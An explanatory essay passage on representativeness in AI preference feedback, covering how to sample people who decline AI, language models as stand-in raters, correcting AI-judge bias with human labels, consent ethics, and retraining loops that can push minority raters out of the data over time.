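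The middle two rows produce almost the same number of answers, so both have a similar sampling error of about 10 points either way, in addition to the range shown. But the range for the smaller group is a fifth as wide, so a developer with a limited budget should follow up with fewer people and put more effort into each. Every follow-up in the table gives 46% if the developer assumes that the remaining refusers resemble those who eventually answered, but people who refuse both a visit and a one-question form may be the firmest decliners.

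### Language models as stand-ins

Asking a language model to answer as Maureen would be much cheaper. A developer could describe a retired nurse who distrusts AI and have the model rate thousands of answers overnight. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' answers with those of the people the models were imitating.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models on texts that 971 people had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. For each text, they compared how a model's ratings and a human group's ratings were distributed over a five-point scale. Their similarity score is 1 for an exact match and falls with how many ratings would have to move, and how far, to match. When the models were given no description of a rater, they matched White and college-educated people best. Among models without instruction training, the score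 was 0.089 lower for Black raters than for White ones, which is equivalent to moving more than a third of the ratings by one point.

Describing the rater often made things worse. Averaged over all groups, a description had little effect on models trained to follow instructions, but it moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness. In one example, four women rated a coarse comment about abortion laws. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. A large Llama model told to answer as a woman put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the top half of the scale. Four women are too few to support a conclusion, but their ratings were much more spread out than the model's probabilities.

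In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o much richer descriptions, including each participant's demographic traits, values and written wishes for AI. It then ranked the same four models that the participant had ranked:

| Who picks the participant's favourite of four models | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
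| The participant's own scores from the same session | 68.8% |

The stand-ins did far better at matching people's average preferences, with correlations of 0.98 or higher. But the comparison covered only four models, and the version given the real conversations swapped the top two. The stand-ins also differed less from one another than real people did, and were more affected by where an answer appeared on the screen.

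Newer models may imitate people better than GPT-4o does. But neither study tested simulations of people who refuse AI, and almost everyone in PRISM-X had used it by then. A developer can check simulated decliners only against real decliners' answers, so it would have to recruit some anyway. Until it does, simulated answers are useful for trying out a questionnaire, but they don't narrow the range of possible results.

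### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

AI judges can still stretch a small budget for human ratings. Suppose an AI judge prefers A in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. People also judge a further 400, chosen at random, and prefer A in 60% of them where the AI judge again prefers it in 70%. The correction works like the doubly robust estimate:

estimate = AI average on the large set + average of (human − AI) on the small set

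This gives 70% − 10%, or 60%. The gain in precision depends on how often the AI judge and the people agree on individual comparisons. The estimate is as precise as one from about 480 human labels if they disagree on 20% of comparisons, and about 810 if they disagree on 12%.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) build this correction into training in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. Their method computes the usual training loss from AI labels, uses the human-labelled comparisons to estimate how far those labels distort it, and subtracts the distortion. It can also reweight the human-labelled comparisons if their answers came from a different language model. In tests on film-review sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, the method performed nearly as well as training on all the available clean labels. Simply mixing a few human labels with many AI labels does not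 generally remove the AI judge's bias.

The correction moves the AI judge's estimate towards the views of the people who supplied the human labels. If all 400 labels came from users, the corrected estimate is 60%, even if support among all adults is 49.8%, as in the earlier example. Xia and colleagues' method reweights for which answers people judged, not for who judged them, and their analysis assumes that the human and AI data cover the same mix of prompts.

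If a developer also collected labels from randomly chosen non-users, it could correct the AI judge's labels separately for users and non-users, then weight each group's result by its share of the population. How much the AI labels improve the estimate's precision would then depend on how well they predict non-users' labels. If the two matched only half the time, adding the AI labels would make the estimate less precise than using the non-users' labels alone, unless the analyst gave the AI labels less weight.

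### Pressing people who object

AI affects people who don't use it, so a developer has good reason to ask for their views, but they don't owe it an answer. Someone who believes that AI companies took writers' work without permission may see rating a chatbot's answers as taking part in the wrongdoing. Sending a fourth letter that offers £50 does not address that objection, and the people most likely to give in are those who need the money. Some objectors have already contributed against their will. Ziems and colleagues note that many people whose writing went into training data never knew about it.

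Good sampling and honest consent can conflict. People who dislike AI are more likely to accept an invitation to judge some written advice than one to improve a chatbot. A neutral invitation is defensible if people learn what their answers are for and who is paying before they answer anything, but it is not defensible to conceal that a company will train on those answers.

Measuring what decliners want doesn't require training on their answers, so a consent form can separate the two. One box could allow a researcher to count the answers in published results, another to test models with them, and a third to train on them. If Maureen ticked only the first, the developer would still learn how far its users' ratings are from her preferences. A university or statistics office could run the study and publish only the totals, which might reassure people who would never reply to an AI company. PRISM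 gave participants 14 days to withdraw their data. A company should allow a similar period before training, because removing one person's influence from a finished model is hard.

A company could also use consultation as advertising by inviting its critics, changing nothing and still announcing that it had listened to them. This would be harder if the company published what the critics asked for, which requests it turned down, and why.

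Following up with people who haven't replied is easier to justify than following up with people who have refused. The letter may have gone to an old address or the form may have been too long, and a visit or a single printed question can fix that. A clear no should end the contact. The reply card could include a box for people who don't want to take part because they object to AI. If Maureen ticks it, the developer learns something about whether she wants AI used at all, but not whether she prefers A or B, so the published range should be wide enough to allow for either preference.

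## How the skew can grow or shrink as models are retrained

Recruiting the people who are missing corrects one round of feedback. But developers retrain their models again and again, and each version affects who is still around to judge the next. A skew can grow this way without anybody changing their mind:

1. A developer trains a model on feedback from the people present, so it best suits the largest group among them.
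2. People with other tastes get answers that suit them less well, and more of them leave.
3. The next batch of feedback contains fewer of their judgments.
4. The developer trains the next version on that batch, and it suits them even less.

Suppose 1,000 raters each rate a chatbot once a round. The 400 wary raters mostly prefer short answers, and the 600 trusting raters mostly prefer long ones. Each round, 80% of the wary raters and 95% of the trusting ones stay, and nobody new joins.

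| Round | Wary raters | Trusting raters | Wary share of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| 1 | 320 | 570 | 36% |
| 2 | 256 | 542 | 32% |
| 3 | 205 | 514 | 28% |
| 4 | 164 | 489 | 25% |
| 5 | 131 | 464 | 22% |

If 30% of wary raters and 70% of trusting ones prefer the long answer, support for it rises from 54% to 61% over the five rounds. Under the training formula, with equal starting odds and a penalty of 0.1, the model's rate of giving the short answer would fall from 17% to 1%. The example keeps the retention rates fixed, but wary raters would probably leave faster as short answers became rarer.

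Newcomers slow the decline in the wary share but may not stop it. Suppose 80 wary and 120 trusting people join each round, the same 40% to 60% split as at the start. The wary group stays at 400, but the trusting group keeps growing, so the wary share drops to 28% after five rounds and eventually to 14%. A developer who counted only the wary group's members would miss this drop. To keep their share at 40%, wary people would have to make up 73% of newcomers.

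Keeping old feedback also reduces the skew. If the developer trained on all six batches, wary raters would supply 32% of the ratings instead of 22%, though many of those ratings would compare answers from outdated models. Giving the 131 remaining wary raters extra weight is less reliable, because they may not represent the 269 who left.

### Repeated training with a single model

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) analyses this loop mathematically. It assumes a single service, where the share of a group that stays depends only on the model's average error for that group, and a fixed number of newcomers from each group arrives every round. The developer then retrains the model to minimise average error over everyone present.

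They showed that this process can make a fair model unfair. In one simulation, two groups each began with 1,000 people and gained 1,000 newcomers per round. At first, a single rule classified both groups accurately. Then chance gave one group slightly more data, retraining favoured that group, and after 500 rounds the other had almost vanished from the data.

A simpler example from the same paper shows how a small lead can grow. Half of the users want the answer −1, the other half want 1, and a user's error is the squared distance from what they want. The model answers with the average, 0, so everyone has an error of 1. If the share of users who stay is e^(−error), 37% of each group stay, and newcomers replace the rest. If one group reaches 51% of users, the average moves slightly towards what that group wants. Then 38.3% of that group stay, compared with 35.3% of the other, and its share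 rises to 51.1%. At first, its lead grows by about a tenth each round. In general, whether a lead grows depends on how strongly errors affect whether people stay, relative to how quickly newcomers replace those who leave.

If the error is the distance instead of its square, the best single answer is the larger group's, either −1 or 1, even when that group is only slightly larger. Training on comparisons without a penalty has the same flaw, because the model always gives the majority's answer.

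Hashimoto and colleagues propose protecting whichever group the model suits worst, without needing to know who belongs to it. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable reweighting of the data. The developer limits the reweighting by choosing the smallest group it wants to protect. In practice, training ignores errors below a threshold and squares the excess above it. With a threshold of 0.5, an error of 0.4 counts as zero, an error of 0.7 counts as 0.04 and an error of 0.9 counts as 0.16. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this keeps a group above a minimum share of the data if the group starts above that share, makes up more than that share of newcomers and the model's error on the group never gets too large. They acknowledge that the last condition is hard to verify.

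The researchers tested the method on software that suggests the next word of a tweet, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowdworkers retyped tweets with different versions of the software, producing 1,000 sets of responses. Among those retyping African-American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the software from 70% to 85%. It made results slightly worse for those retyping Standard American English. But the researchers simulated the later rounds from people's stated intentions, so nobody left in practice. They also chose which tweets each person typed, so the typists did not necessarily write that way themselves.

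In preference data, this remedy conflicts with Cai and Li's filter for careless raters. A reward model predicts both Maureen's and a random clicker's choices badly, so the filter would discard the same ratings that the remedy would emphasise. Hashimoto and colleagues similarly note that saboteurs' bad data can look like a minority's. The remedy also does nothing for people who have never rated an answer, because they have made no choices on which to measure the model's errors.

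### Several models competing for the same people

Someone who leaves one chatbot may find another that suits them better. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study a market in which groups of users divide their time among several services and shift it towards whichever makes the smallest errors for them. Each service retrains on its current users. The total error across all groups never rises between rounds, and apart from some fragile exceptions, the market can only settle with each group using a single service. A group that one company neglects can therefore end up with another company's model, built largely for that group.

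The market can also settle into a bad arrangement, as in this variation on one of Dean and colleagues' examples. On a scale of detail, one group with 45% of users wants answers at 0, another with 45% wants answers at 1, and a third with 10% wants answers at 5. With two services, the best arrangement has one answering at 0.5 for both large groups and the other at 5. But suppose one service starts with only the first group and answers at 0. The other two groups share the second service, which answers at its users' average, about 1.7. Nobody would gain by switching, and retraining changes neither service. If errors grow with the square of the distance between the answer and what the user wants, the total error is nearly six times that of the best arrangement, and the smallest group bears about four-fifths of it. In Dean and colleagues' simulations, adding services reduced the total error but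 left some groups worse off.

These results assume that people's tastes stay fixed, that there are at least as many groups as services, and that each group's error is bowl-shaped, so retraining can't get stuck on the way to the best model for current users. Dean and colleagues allow for people who opt out by adding an imaginary service that never changes. A group that prefers this service to every real chatbot could keep choosing it indefinitely, and no company would get data on the group's tastes.

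In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) study how well each company's model would suit the whole population, including people who chose a rival. They assume that a user follows a fixed brand preference with probability τ and otherwise picks the most accurate service. For any τ of at least one half, they construct markets with an "overspecialization trap", in which one company's model fits its own users perfectly but is arbitrarily bad for the population, even though a single model could suit everyone. This is compatible with Dean and colleagues' result, because users can be happy with the services they chose while each company learns about only part of the public. The trap is the more relevant finding for a developer that wants its feedback to represent all adults.

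Narang and colleagues propose that a company query rivals' models and train partly on the answers. In a test that predicted people's employment from census data, this raised one model's accuracy across the population from about 60% to 78%, within about a point of a model trained on everybody's data. As few as 50 of the rivals' answers gave most of the improvement. But the researchers simulated the brand preferences, and their proofs cover only simple models. The method also requires rivals with useful information about the missing people. No chatbot company has ratings from people who use no chatbots, so training on other companies' answers wouldn't reveal what Maureen wants.

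### Evidence from deployed chatbots

No published study isolates the full loop in a deployed chatbot, but there is some evidence for individual steps. Fine-tuning can make a model suit some people less well. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), a study of models' fit with cultural values, found that fine-tuning reduced the fit for one Nigerian profile in every model family tested. In the Qwen models, the score dropped from 51.5 to 37.6. Nam and colleagues found a weak link at Google between negative messages and later non-use, which suggests that dissatisfied people may leave.

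Many people do leave individual products. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that the major AI providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. PNC Bank data reported in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* suggest that subscriptions are "getting stickier", which could be true even if retention is still low. But payments are a poor measure of who stops giving feedback, because someone who cancels a subscription may keep using the free version and rating its answers, and only 2.9% of consumers were paying for any of the four main providers in April 2026.

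Egan and colleagues also found that consumers switch providers more around major model releases and have fairly weak attachments to particular companies. Brand preference may therefore determine fewer than half of these consumers' choices, in which case Narang and colleagues' proof would not apply. However, Narang and colleagues' simulations still produced large gaps when brand preference determined only 30% of choices.

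Consumers increasingly treat the main AI services as substitutes, according to Egan and colleagues, which makes it easy to leave one for a rival. But the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested nearly all leaned towards the same values, so someone who disliked those values in one chatbot might find them in the next. Variety could still be valuable. In a simulation based on Arena votes, sending each question to the model that best suited the individual user won 65% of contests against always using the model with the highest average rating. Sending each question to the model that best suited the average user won only 54%. Fradkin and colleagues warn that if people stay with one provider, companies may concentrate on average tastes and neglect less common ones.

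Better and cheaper tools are drawing in new kinds of users. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT use has grown fastest, in percentage terms, in Africa and Asia, and that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Its free and low-cost plans probably helped. In the United States, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, with growth in every demographic group. The 65% figure is well above Pew's for chatbot use, so the trend is more informative than the level.

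New products seem to attract some of these people without taking many users from older products. According to a University of Maryland summary of research on seven AI assistants, major launches between 2023 and 2025 tended to coincide with growth across the whole market. ChatGPT's early users were mostly men, but the gender gap later narrowed. It should have widened if the loop had been the strongest influence on who used ChatGPT.

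The loop could still exist despite this growth, because new users can outnumber those who leave. For example, the number of users over 35 could rise every month while those who dislike chatty answers keep leaving. Figures on age, gender and country also don't show whether people with unusual tastes are staying. The evidence from deployed chatbots is stronger for a broadening user base than for a shrinking one, but it includes little about the tastes that matter most for training.

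### Tracking the loop from one version to the next

OpenAI has warned against assuming that adoption gaps will close on their own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says more women than men now use ChatGPT*. To see whether its feedback is coming from a narrower range of people, a developer should track which users leave and why, who supplies each round of training data, and how an outside panel judges each version of the model.

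**Departures by group.** For each group active before an update, the developer should measure what share is still active a few months later. The developer could group people by age or country, but grouping them by how badly the reward model predicted their past choices may work better. If the worst-predicted tenth of raters leave faster than the rest, the second step of the loop may be under way. If 80% of one group and 95% of another are still active, 100 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference, while detecting 93% against 95% takes more than 2,000 per group.

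**Reasons for leaving.** Existing surveys of people who quit are too vague to help much, so the developer needs to ask its own former users whether they disliked the answers, worried about privacy, no longer needed the tool or switched to a competitor. It should ask people who stayed the same questions. If both groups complain equally about long answers, length probably isn't why people leave. Many former users won't reply, so the developer should follow up persistently with a small random sample of them.

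For each training round, the developer should record each group's share of the judgments that remain after all filtering, and how many came from newcomers. It could also add judgments from outside its user base to every round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn only from their own outputs, as selected by users whose tastes change with what they see. In its theory, an output with an early advantage eventually takes over, but adding enough outside data to each round leads the model to the same result from any starting point. The choice of outside data therefore matters, because a skewed source would produce a stable but skewed model.

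A panel that includes decliners should compare each new version with the same old one, on the same prompts. If 60% of users but only 45% of the panel prefer the new version, the update has pleased current users at the expense of others. The developer must keep the panel's answers out of training, or it will end up tuning the model to the panel. Decliners on the panel may start using AI, as most of the non-users who returned for Kirk and colleagues' second study had done, so the panel needs new decliners from time to time. New members should join before old ones leave, so that a change in the panel doesn't look like a change in the model.

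Better measurement of current users can't replace such a panel. *Why Good Experience Can End Joint Activity* (2026), an economic theory paper on cooperation, shows that when people can learn only by taking part, a decision to stop can last indefinitely because no new evidence arrives. More precise feedback from participants doesn't help once they have stopped taking part. Likewise, if Maureen gave up on a chatbot because of its long answers and the company later shortened them, she might never find out, and the company might never learn that she would have liked the shorter ones.
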